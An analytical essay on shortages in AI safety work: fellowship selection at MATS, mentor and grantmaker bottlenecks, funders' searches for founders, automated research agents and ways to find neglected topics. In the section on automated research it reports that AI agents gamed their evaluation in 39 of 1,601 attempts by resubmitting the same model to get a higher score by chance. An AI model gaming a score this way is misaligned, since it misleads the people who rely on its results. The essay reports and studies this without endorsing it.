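
AI safety organisations turn away thousands of applicants, but most of these are newcomers, and the organisations struggle to find experienced researchers, managers and grantmakers. If better-paid jobs drew 24 technical researchers a year away from safety, as in the example above, they may therefore be hard to replace despite the number of applicants.

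### Applications and places

For its summer 2026 round, MATS received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers. It first used a language model to screen out people who clearly fell short. On the empirical track, by far the largest, it then used a model to score each remaining applicant, with research skills counting for 50%, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%. People with high enough scores could apply to particular mentors, who tested, interviewed and ranked them.

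| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Applied to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, an interview or a ranking | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The odds varied by subject. Of the people who chose the empirical track, 6.4% got an offer, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for computing infrastructure. (Applicants could choose several tracks, so these groups overlap.)

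Grants for established researchers are nearly as hard to get. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in its first round, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7.5% of applications. Most rejections came before the shortlist, and 59% of shortlisted proposals were funded.

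MATS is not among the most selective fellowships. A spring 2026 review of the field's hiring found that many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, it projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete a fellowship that year, about twice McAleese's 2025 estimate of the field's total workforce. The review also found that many programmes accept fewer people than they have room for, so a shortage of places can't explain all the rejections.

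### Why rejection rates overstate the surplus

Acceptance rates count applications, and the same people apply to several programmes. Suppose five programmes have 114 places each, and the same 2,000 people apply to all of them. Each programme turns away 94% of its applicants, and together they send 9,430 rejections. But there are 570 places for 2,000 people, so 28.5% of the applicants get a place if nobody takes more than one.

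An applicant can do a similar calculation. With a 5.7% chance at each of five programmes, and independent decisions, the chance of at least one offer is

1 − (1 − 0.057)^5 = 25%

At 3% each, it is 14%.

The decisions aren't independent, because programmes look for similar qualities. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides the empirical applicants into fifths by composite score. Mentors ranked 28.7% of the top fifth, 8.4% of the next and about 2% of everyone else. On that track, 73% of ranked applicants got an offer. If that rate held for every group, and four other programmes had the same odds, someone in the top fifth who applied to all five would have a 69% chance of at least one offer, compared with 8% for someone in the bottom three-fifths. The average of 25% therefore combines a group of people who will probably get in somewhere with a much larger group who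 probably won't get in anywhere.

The number of people that mentors wanted but couldn't take also seems small. They ranked 189 applicants, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. With unlimited places, those lists would have given MATS another 63 fellows, far fewer than the 2,077 people who got no offer. The true number is probably higher than 63, because mentors may stop ranking people once they have enough names, and they never reviewed most of the applicants who fell short on the composite score, but 2,000 rejections still don't mean that 2,000 researchers are ready to start work.

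### Good applicants who are turned away

But the applicants who get in aren't necessarily the best. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared information from applications with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. In three successive rounds, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. MATS concludes that fine ranking within the top fifth of applicants is "largely guesswork".

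Each of these comparisons covers only 55 to 67 fellows, all of whom MATS had already admitted. Their applications were probably much more alike than those of the whole pool, which makes applications look less informative than they are. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of who plays best among professional basketball players, even though it is a good predictor of who could become one.

Even a fairly informative application process can turn away most of the best applicants. Suppose application scores explained 25% of the variation in how well all 2,203 applicants would perform, and that both scores and performance followed a bell curve. If MATS made offers to the 126 highest scorers, only about 32 of them would be among the 126 best performers. If the scores explained 50% of the variation, just over 50 would be. Selection would still be well worth doing, because a lottery would find only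 about seven.

Some tests seem to add little. MATS (2026) reviewed five rounds and found that a coding test predicted who got in. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a 70–78% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Among fellows, however, test scores had about zero correlation with mentors' later ratings. MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. Selection may partly explain the lack of correlation, because a mentor who accepts someone with a weak coding score usually has another good reason to want them.

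MATS also tried to measure research taste, the ability to judge which research is worth doing, by asking applicants to assess an invented research project about nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of the people who exceeded expectations on the test and 12% of those who fell below them. The test predicted rankings about as well as the composite score did, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so using both should work better than using either alone. The 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools averaged almost the same score as the top group, so take-home written tests of judgment may not stay useful for long.

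A rejection is therefore weak evidence about an applicant's ability, especially if they came close. People who reapply to MATS do better than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them pass the early stages. That could be because they have improved or because only the stronger ones try again. Programmes could lose fewer good people by referring applicants they narrowly reject to one another. But MATS doesn't expect better selection to greatly improve the quality of its fellows. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four rounds, even though the selection process changed.

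### Why one more mentor can matter more than a hundred applicants

A fellowship needs several things at once. A simple model treats them as ingredients in a recipe, where having too much of one can't make up for too little of another:

number of fellows = the smallest of
- suitable applicants
- mentors × fellows per mentor
- managers × fellows per manager
- budget ÷ cost per fellow

MATS has about 100 mentors and 120 fellows in each round, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. The other numbers in this example are invented.

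| Resource | Amount | Fellows it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Mentors, at 1.2 fellows each | 100 | 120 |
| Managers, at 10 fellows each | 14 | 140 |
| Budget, at $70,000 per fellow | $9.8 million | 140 |

The programme has only enough mentors for 120 fellows per round, so neither another hundred suitable applicants nor another $1 million would increase that number. One more mentor would add 1.2 fellows per round. If she stayed for five years, with two rounds a year, she would add 12 in total, but she would have less time for her own research. With 17 more mentors, the programme could take 140 fellows per round. Going beyond that would require more managers and money as well as more mentors.

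This is why the field can be short of money one year and short of people the next. Each time someone fixes one shortage, the next one starts to matter. The model also explains some of the hiring problem outside fellowships. An organisation with nobody free to supervise will want only newcomers who can work alone and will reject nearly everyone else, however many people apply.

In practice, the ratio of fellows to mentors can vary. If each mentor took two fellows, the same 100 mentors could supervise 200, though each fellow would get less attention. Mentors may well be willing to take more than one. *MATS mentor selection* reports that 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, about 2.6 each, for the winter 2024–25 round, when MATS expected to have 80 places.

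At that time MATS was turning away mentors as well as applicants, which doesn't fit a simple shortage of mentors. One commenter, knowing how busy senior researchers were, called the number of volunteers "wild". Either MATS was limited by its other resources, or it was short of mentors whose research it rated highly. Quality seems to have mattered, because MATS asked expert advisers to judge the would-be mentors' research directions. The field has grown a lot since then, so mentors may be scarcer now. MATS could test this by publishing how many would-be mentors it rejects and why.

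### The dispute over grantmakers

Funders describe a similar shortage among their own staff. In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who runs a team at Coefficient Giving, claimed in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that most of the new money for AI safety was held up because only a tiny number of people could find and assess projects.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who named five organisations that could use another $10 million, doubted that assessment was so hard. He pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people, sometimes including him, to investigate applications for a month or two and then give away millions of dollars. If this works, he argued, Coefficient Giving could do the same instead of begging for grantmakers while good organisations lack money. Otherwise, he said, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

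Muehlhauser replied that the new staff would mostly work out what the field lacks, design an organisation to provide it and recruit someone to run it. He said this takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, which as far as he knew was nearly all that the Survival and Flourishing Fund did. He also said that Coefficient Giving already supported many of the fund's grantees. Another commenter noted that almost all of Alexander's five examples had received money from Coefficient Giving, most within the past year.

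This reply answers much of Alexander's objection, but it also changes the original claim. If the staff are mainly needed to create organisations, less of the money is idle because nobody is available to read applications, and more because the organisations it would fund don't exist yet.

Marcus Abramovitch made the objection with numbers. He divided his estimate of 1,400 people in AI safety by about 50 grantmakers:

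1,400 ÷ 50 = 28

If an average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker looks after fewer than three organisations. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants, and many grants are renewals that should need less review. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving answered that grantmakers should be compared with everyone who could work on safety if someone funded them. Renewals also take time, because grantmakers advise organisations on strategy and help them hire. Abramovitch wasn't convinced, and argued that if funders have more money than good projects, perhaps some grantmakers should leave and run projects themselves.

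The $1.85 billion that thirteen funders expect to give in 2026 is $37 million for each of the same 50 grantmakers, which sounds like a heavy workload. It is also about $1.3 million for every person in Abramovitch's estimate of the workforce. That figure supports both Muehlhauser's view that funders need to bring in new people and organisations and Abramovitch's view that the field has a greater shortage of people to do the work than of people to fund it. Some of the money will pay for computing or for later years, but the existing workforce still couldn't absorb all of it as salaries.

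In July, another commenter, Aaron Scher, set out when hiring more grantmakers makes sense. The table adapts his four cases.

| | Plenty of money | Little money |
|---|---|---|
| **Many strong applicants** | More grantmakers help to avoid harmful grants, though a lower bar might work too | A few grantmakers decide who gets it |
| **Few strong applicants** | Grantmakers are useful only if they can create good projects | Grantmakers should raise money or do other work |

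Scher thinks the field has plenty of money and few strong applicants. If so, the value of another grantmaker depends on whether funders can create good organisations by designing them and recruiting founders, and he hadn't seen enough evidence that they can. Muehlhauser says his team has had "strong success" with this approach, but the post doesn't list the organisations or compare them with ones that began as ordinary applications. That comparison would do more to settle the dispute than any ratio of staff to grants.

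Coefficient Giving's hiring shows the same mismatch as the fellowships. It extended its May deadline for lack of applications, but then told a rejected applicant, who posted the email in June, that it had received more than 1,500. That total doesn't show how many applicants could do the job, but commenters took it as proof that the shortage was imaginary, and one accused organisations of "playing status games" with their rejection rates. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote that many of the bright, committed people he had considered lacked other traits the work requires.

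Robi Rahman made a better criticism when he asked why Coefficient Giving didn't offer the job to the runner-up after its first choice declined. Muehlhauser said that it sometimes does, but that it won't hire below a high bar, partly because managers have little time to spare. Whether that is sensible depends on how much of a manager's time a weaker recruit would need. Suppose a runner-up would move $24 million a year to good projects, and a manager moves $100 million. If the recruit takes up a tenth of the manager's time, the manager moves $10 million less and the funder still gains $14 million. If the recruit takes up a third, the funder loses about $9 million. A funder should probably accept more risk than usual when millions would otherwise go unspent, but it still has to account for the time managers would lose.

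Funders could also spend less time on each grant. One commenter suggested they be less rigorous, and Hazell thought they were already moving that way. This would help most with renewals and small grants, where mistakes do little damage, but it wouldn't help much with finding founders.

### The search for founders

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is looking for "philanthropic founders", people who want to build something the market won't pay for. It compares AI with industries that have independent safety institutions, such as aviation with its accident investigators and medicine with its trial regulators. The programme describes top talent as the bottleneck. Besides its open call, it pays a bounty for successful referrals, employs talent scouts, and plans pitch days and workshops with other groups.

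A successful founder could ease several shortages by creating an organisation that funders can support and newcomers can join. But a new organisation also needs senior staff. If it hires three experienced researchers from existing groups, those groups lose three supervisors, and the field may gain fewer junior jobs than the new organisation advertises. The gain is larger if founders and senior staff come from outside AI safety, which is a good reason to use scouts who look beyond the usual networks.

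EA Funds, which closed the Long-Term Future Fund in August, also thinks organisations are the scarce resource, but it plans to get more of them in a different way. Its new Transformative AI Fund will make small, early grants, typically below $150,000, to anyone with a promising idea. EA Funds argues that the number of founders isn't fixed. Starting an organisation often means giving up a secure job for months of uncertain fundraising, so a quick first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a trial goes ahead. The Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each.

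A funder that designs an organisation and then looks for a founder can only create things its staff have thought of, while one that waits for applications will receive ideas they hadn't considered but may wait a long time for the specific institution it wants. Coefficient Giving closed one open call for proposals to free up staff for its own projects, so it helps that another funder is taking applications. But the new fund has only about $1 million to start with, and it expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few large successes to make up for the rest.

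### What automated research changes

AI can now do some of the work that safety organisations used to give to junior researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small models, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the results before trying again. The agents couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model or see the test questions.

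The best methods reduced all ten faults and beat the untrained model on a test hidden from the agents. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The contest was unequal because the researchers submitted one idea and couldn't revise it, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150. But being able to try 150 ideas is a large part of the agents' advantage, and it is cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, though the $960 doesn't include the chips used for training.

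More surprisingly, Chen and colleagues found that the agents performed about equally well in 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea and 30 that didn't. They conclude that current agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them on problems like these. The agents still relied heavily on the published literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals built on the same kind of published method. When the experimenters removed the literature review from one run, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%.

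The experiment shows that agents can do without a senior researcher's advice on a well-defined problem, but someone has to define the problem first. People chose the faults and built the tests, and they can't build a test for a fault nobody has noticed. The agents also needed supervision because they cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

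In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a November post, frmsaul expects that as agents take over tasks with a clear numerical score, people will move towards identifying threats, designing new measurements and interpreting surprising results. These jobs depend on judgment, which experienced researchers are supposed to have and newcomers usually still have to learn.

Models don't yet seem good at this kind of judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A model wrote the proposals, and researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree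 with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

Better general ability doesn't seem to help much. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, random guesses would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

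The test has other weaknesses. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Experienced researchers also disagree with one another. Their estimated agreement was 53% before they discussed the proposals, and it reached 77% only after Baig and colleagues removed the less certain and closer cases. A model that disagrees with them isn't always wrong, and a newcomer whose proposal one mentor dislikes might do better with another.

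Two other studies support the idea that models struggle more with choosing an approach than with carrying it out. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four research areas with human papers published the following year. The models took up similar tasks and methods, but rarely reached the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human papers on chance of success. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, but dropped them because of poor data and never seriously changed course. The study covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew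 they were judging AI-written papers and may have preferred their own approach.

In the recipe model, an agent that does a junior researcher's work is like another suitable applicant, which the field already has plenty of. It won't increase output much unless it also saves mentors' time, for example by checking experiments or summarising results. If agents let each mentor supervise 2.4 fellows instead of 1.2, MATS's 100 mentors could take 240 fellows, provided MATS had the managers and money. But if every agent needs someone experienced to check it for cheating and decide what to try next, cheap agents will make senior researchers even scarcer.

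Agents may also compete with the applicants. The MATS stipend works out at about $40 an hour for a normal working week, ten times what Chen and colleagues paid for an agent, so a mentor who only wants experiments done may choose the agent. That would save money now, but today's fellows would become mentors in five years. A field that stops training them will eventually have even fewer mentors, who are already its worst shortage. How much this matters depends partly on whether AI can do the mentors' work by then.

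## Finding which research topics are under-served

When mentors are scarce, it matters what each new one works on, and a funder who recruits founders has to decide what to ask them to build. Both choices require a way to tell which topics get less effort than they deserve.

The usual procedure has five steps, though few people carry out all of them:

1. Divide the field into topics.
2. Measure how much effort each topic gets now.
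3. Estimate how much effort each topic deserves.
4. Subtract current effort from deserved effort.
5. Find out why any shortfall exists.

Every step except the subtraction requires judgment. Interpretability looks crowded as a single topic, with 657 conference papers, but splitting it into ten topics may reveal two with almost no papers. The choice of measure also matters, since control looks tiny by its nine conference papers but much larger by the grants to Redwood Research, which developed much of this work. How much a topic deserves depends on which harms a person cares about most. The last step relies heavily on interviews because people seldom write down why they didn't study something.

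### Maps of the literature

Literature maps deal with the first two steps. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covered only technical work on models before release, so it can't show whether companies study what happens once people use their products.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) draws on the same collection of papers but includes research on deployed systems. It searches the titles and abstracts of generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities for keywords in eight high-stakes areas. For papers from several institutions, it divides credit by number of authors.

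| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together, these areas accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper in the full sample, but 6.6 on misinformation and only 1.2 on accuracy. This makes commercial sense, because customers notice when a chatbot invents a fact, while misinformation often harms people who aren't the company's customers.

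The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety, so they would be small even if safety researchers were very interested in these areas. Of the papers that Strauss and colleagues classed as safety and reliability research, roughly 17% match these areas, counting companies and universities together. We can't tell from these percentages whether the areas get too little research, since that depends on how much they deserve.

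Keyword searches also miss relevant papers. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Their listed search terms for behaviour include "addictive" and "persuasive" but not "companion" or "loneliness", so they may have missed papers on people who fall in love with a chatbot. Their sample also ends in March 2025 and covers only some universities.

A map of topics can miss shortages in work that every topic needs, such as replication. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten alignment papers for any mention of an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team test of the main claim, and found none. With so few papers, the true share that mention one could be as high as 28%. Replications also tend to appear after the paper they test, so the original can't cite them. A fairer check would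 start with papers from two or three years ago and look for later attempts to reproduce them.

### Networks of co-authors

Another approach is to look for gaps between groups of researchers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller used 6,442 safety and ethics papers to build a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of them. They linked coauthors, then measured homophily, the share of links that join two people in the same group.

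Overall homophily was 83.1%. It was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than both because a link between the fields counts once in the overall total but lowers the figures for both groups. The percentages fit a network with 36 links between the fields for every 100 within safety and 77 within ethics:

(100 + 77) ÷ (100 + 77 + 36) = 83.1%

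If researchers with the same numbers of links had paired up without regard to field, homophily would have been about 51%. So safety and ethics researchers work mostly with others in their own field.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of this concentration therefore arises because a few people in the network write papers with many others, and it has little to do with a split between safety and ethics.

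Researchers can use a network like this to decide where to look for neglected topics. For example, few people have the expertise in both fields needed to study whether a filter that blocks dangerous requests also blocks harmless ones from speakers of a minority dialect. Roytburg and Miller recommend shared benchmarks that test both resistance to jailbreaks and fairness between groups. But 9.5% of the papers in their collection already matched keywords from both fields, and the network doesn't show whether that is too few. Two groups may also work separately because they are answering different questions.

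### Asking experts what topics deserve

Researchers usually estimate how much effort a topic deserves by asking experts. The newest large survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds. It was a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. With practical safeguards in place, five remained above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power.

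These ratings can reasonably be used to weight importance, but they apply to risks rather than research topics. For example, competition between AI developers tied for the highest average severity, but it is hard to say what a researcher could do about it. The experts weren't asked how much progress more research would bring.

A survey's wording also determines some of its results. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so a risk could reach the top of their scale through financial losses alone. The scale had no category for harm to AI systems. The survey included a question about AI welfare, but several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question, and Saeri and colleagues left that risk out of their main comparison. Someone who used the comparison to choose research topics would give AI welfare no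 weight, for reasons unrelated to its importance.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 topics and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about, of whom 53 did. Respondents rated a topic's importance by how strongly they agreed that solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion of damage. They rated its tractability by how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two average ratings, each out of five.

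| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Product | People who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
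| Analysing features and circuits inside models | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |

The order of the top topics means very little. Only three people rated the importance of the first topic, all at 5. If a fourth had given it a 2, it would have dropped from first place to a tie for eighth. The rating for monitoring agents is more reliable, because nine people rated it and they largely agreed. Respondents also chose which topics to rate, which may have inflated the ratings, because people tend to think well of their own topics.

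The ranking omits another 29 topics that had too few ratings, including every topic under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability. A reader who looks only at the ranking could easily mistake their absence for a low score.

A less obvious problem is that answers to the tractability question may already account for crowding. An extra $10 million achieves less in a crowded topic, so a respondent who knows how much money a topic already gets will rate a crowded one lower. The product is then closer to an estimate of marginal value than of deserved effort, and subtracting current effort would count crowding twice. But respondents often won't know how much money a topic gets, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure it. They base their claim that tests for dangerous capabilities are undercapitalised on ratings and comments rather than funding data.

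Expert opinion can also go out of date quickly. The 17 researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 were most excited about interpretability, tests that treat models as black boxes, and governance research. About a year later, respondents to O'Brien's survey ranked the analysis of features and circuits, a central part of interpretability, 60th out of 76. The two groups were small and different, so opinion may not really have changed. If it did, one explanation is that interpretability had attracted many people in the meantime, as should happen when a gap gets attention.

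### The whole procedure applied to AI security

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, come closest to carrying out every step. AI security includes protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage, containing AI agents that might attack their own operators, and using AI for cyber defence. Gekker and colleagues interviewed five experts and drew up about 60 possible projects. Fourteen people at a workshop added more and rated each one's importance, and seven others rated how much effort it would take. Two researchers then searched for existing efforts that were large enough to make real progress. For each of the final 68 projects, Gekker and colleagues calculated

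cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The formula divides the credit for a project by one plus the number of groups already working on it, so if there are three groups, a fourth gets a quarter of the credit. This is similar to logarithmic returns. Adding one gives a project nobody has started a finite score, because it avoids dividing by zero. But the formula counts a two-person team and a government programme as one effort each, and it can't include work that companies keep secret.

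The ranking changed almost completely when it accounted for effort and existing work. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems had the highest importance score, 46.89, but its cost-effectiveness was 0.18. A public collection of security guides and tools scored only 8.75 for importance but had the highest cost-effectiveness, 2.29. Only two projects, methods for auditing AI companies and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, ranked in the top ten on both measures.

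The ranking also depends heavily on how Gekker and colleagues turned ratings into numbers. They asked raters to score importance from 1 to 5, then converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If all ten members of a panel give a project a 4, it scores 10. If three of them raise their rating to 5, it scores 37. A project that half the panel rates 5 and half rates 2 averages 3.5 on the original scale, which puts it below the project that everyone rates 4. After the conversion it scores 50, five times as much as that project. The conversion is defensible because it follows the descriptions that the raters saw, but it lets a few enthusiasts decide the order.

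Both projects on the two lists also match products or services that some of the researchers' employers sell. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND, a research organisation that employed several of them, sent the work to independent reviewers. The workshop's participants came from industry, government and civil society, so there is no particular reason to think the result is wrong. A second panel, chosen by people with no commercial interest in the projects, would still be worthwhile before anyone spent much money on either one.

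### Agendas and funders' lists

Reviews of research agendas list the research people think is needed, usually without measuring how much of it is being done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It groups research into risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, control, and societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse. The resilience heading was added in 2026 because recent incidents showed that prevention often fails.

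Agendas like this are good for the first step because they reduce the chance of leaving out a whole topic, but they are much less useful for choosing between topics. An agenda that needs the agreement of 100 people will tend to include everyone's favourite, and this one has priorities in seven policy areas with no ranking between them. Even very long lists miss some topics. O'Brien's respondents were given 105 topics and suggested another 16.

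Funders' lists are shorter and come with money. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Coefficient Giving listed 21 research areas in a 2025 call for proposals and planned to spend $40 million on them. The average is less than $2 million per area, about a fifth of the amount in the tractability question. Through Project Tailwind, its current search for founders, the same funder is looking for missing organisations rather than research areas.

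A funder knows things that paper counts can't show, such as which topics it advertised without getting a single good application. But a funder's list of under-served topics can go out of date quickly. Once a large funder names a topic, applicants rush towards it, and the shortage may be over by the time a newcomer has retrained.

### Why a topic can look empty

A low count can have several causes, and only some of them call for more researchers.

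| Why there is little work | How to check | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The topic is unpromising | Ask people who tried it and left | Nothing, or a small trial if experts disagree |
| People do it under another name | Search with words from neighbouring fields | Introducing the groups to each other |
| People publish it elsewhere | Count staff and grants as well as papers | A better count |
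| Researchers can't get data or models | Ask what stopped their last project | Access agreements |
| Good methods exist but nobody uses them | Compare published methods with companies' practice | Standards and incentives |
| Nobody has seriously tried | Rule out the other explanations | Money and people |

Work under another name is the easiest to test for. Someone can search for a topic in two different ways, perhaps by keyword and by following citations, and see how much the results overlap:

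estimated total = papers from search A × papers from search B ÷ papers found by both

If two searches each find 20 papers and 16 of them are the same, the total is probably about 25 and the topic really is small. If only four are the same, the estimate is 100, so both searches have missed most of the work. The formula assumes that a paper found by one search is no more likely to be found by the other. But both searches tend to miss the same obscure reports and blog posts, so the true total is usually higher than the estimate.

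It is harder to find out whether a topic is unpromising, because researchers rarely publish papers about giving up on one. Average ratings can also mislead. Twelve people rated "building verifiable and robust AI architectures" for O'Brien and colleagues, and its averages were middling, at 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability, but raters disagreed about it more than about any other topic in the survey. A funder can leave a topic alone if everyone thinks it is mediocre, but if some experts think it is among the best and others think it is hopeless, a cheap trial could be very valuable, provided the two sides agree beforehand on what result would change their minds.

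Asking researchers about both usefulness and obstacles helps show what else is holding a topic back. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 researchers on how often they used methods that involve human subjects, how useful those methods were, and how much a lack of resources, knowledge or suitable methods had held them back. When researchers consider a method useful but seldom use it, the obstacles they name suggest what to fix. More funding won't persuade many of them to use a method they consider useless.

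Lack of data often holds back research on deployed systems. Companies have logs of what people ask and how the chatbot replies, while outsiders have to work from press reports and a few old collections of conversations. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give vetted researchers access, with legal protection for both sides. Until that happens, extra grants for outside researchers would fund more studies of the same limited data.

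Some harms persist mainly for reasons other than a lack of research. Casper and colleagues consider the science of preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material comparatively mature. They think progress now depends mainly on common standards, adoption, and safeguards that users can't easily remove. Only the last needs much new research. A map of papers might show a gap here, but funding more papers might barely reduce the harm.

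### A worked example

Suppose a foundation wants to compare three topics. All the numbers here are invented.

- *Monitoring* is the development of tools that watch what AI agents do.
- *Companions* is research on how chatbots affect people who use them for company.
- *Proofs* is the search for mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave.

The foundation finds 50 full-time researchers on Monitoring and 35 on Proofs. People who study Companions are scattered, so it counts their papers instead. A keyword search finds 18 from the past year, a citation search finds 15, and nine appear in both, so the foundation estimates that there are 18 × 15 ÷ 9 = 30 papers in total. At two papers per researcher, that is 15 people.

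A panel then rates each topic's importance and tractability out of five. Importance is the harm that a solution would prevent, and tractability is the progress that would come from doubling the topic's resources. Tractability defined this way excludes crowding, so the foundation won't count it twice. By the earlier formula for research gaps, each topic should get a share of the 100 researchers in proportion to its weight (importance times tractability).

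| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Weight | Deserved researchers | Current researchers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 4.5 | 4 | 18 | 45 | 50 | −5 |
| Companions | 3 | 4 | 12 | 30 | 15 | +15 |
| Proofs | 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 25 | 35 | −10 |

The companions topic is 15 researchers short, and adding one researcher there would do more than twice as much good as adding one to either of the other topics.

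The foundation then asks another panel. Its members care mainly about disasters that kill many people at once, so they rate the importance of Companions at 1.5. They also expect AI to write most of the proofs, so they raise the tractability of Proofs to 4. The weights become 18, 6 and 16. The 15 researchers in Companions now match its weight, and Proofs has five too few.

Topic boundaries matter just as much. Suppose 25 psychologists study emotional dependence on technology, including chatbots, and publish in journals that neither search covered. If the foundation counts them under Companions, the total rises to 125 researchers. With the first panel's weights, Companions then has 2.5 researchers too many, Proofs has 3.8 too many, and Monitoring, which looked overstaffed before, is 6.3 short.

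The foundation could also split Monitoring into work on single agents, with 47 researchers, and work on groups of agents, with three. If the panel gives each half the same ratings that it gave the whole, each half gets a weight of 18. The weights would then justify 62 researchers for Monitoring instead of 45, even though nobody has learned anything new about it. Ratings are easiest to misuse here, because anyone who wants more money for a topic could get it by dividing it into smaller topics.

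To prevent this, the foundation splits the original weight evenly between the two halves, giving each a weight of nine. Each half's share of the original 100 researchers is then 22.5. The half on single agents has 24.5 researchers more than its share, and the half on groups of agents has 19.5 fewer.

| Version | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|
| First panel | Companions, 15 researchers |
| Second panel | Proofs, 5 |
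| Psychologists counted | Monitoring, 6.3 |
| Monitoring split in two | Groups of agents, 19.5 |

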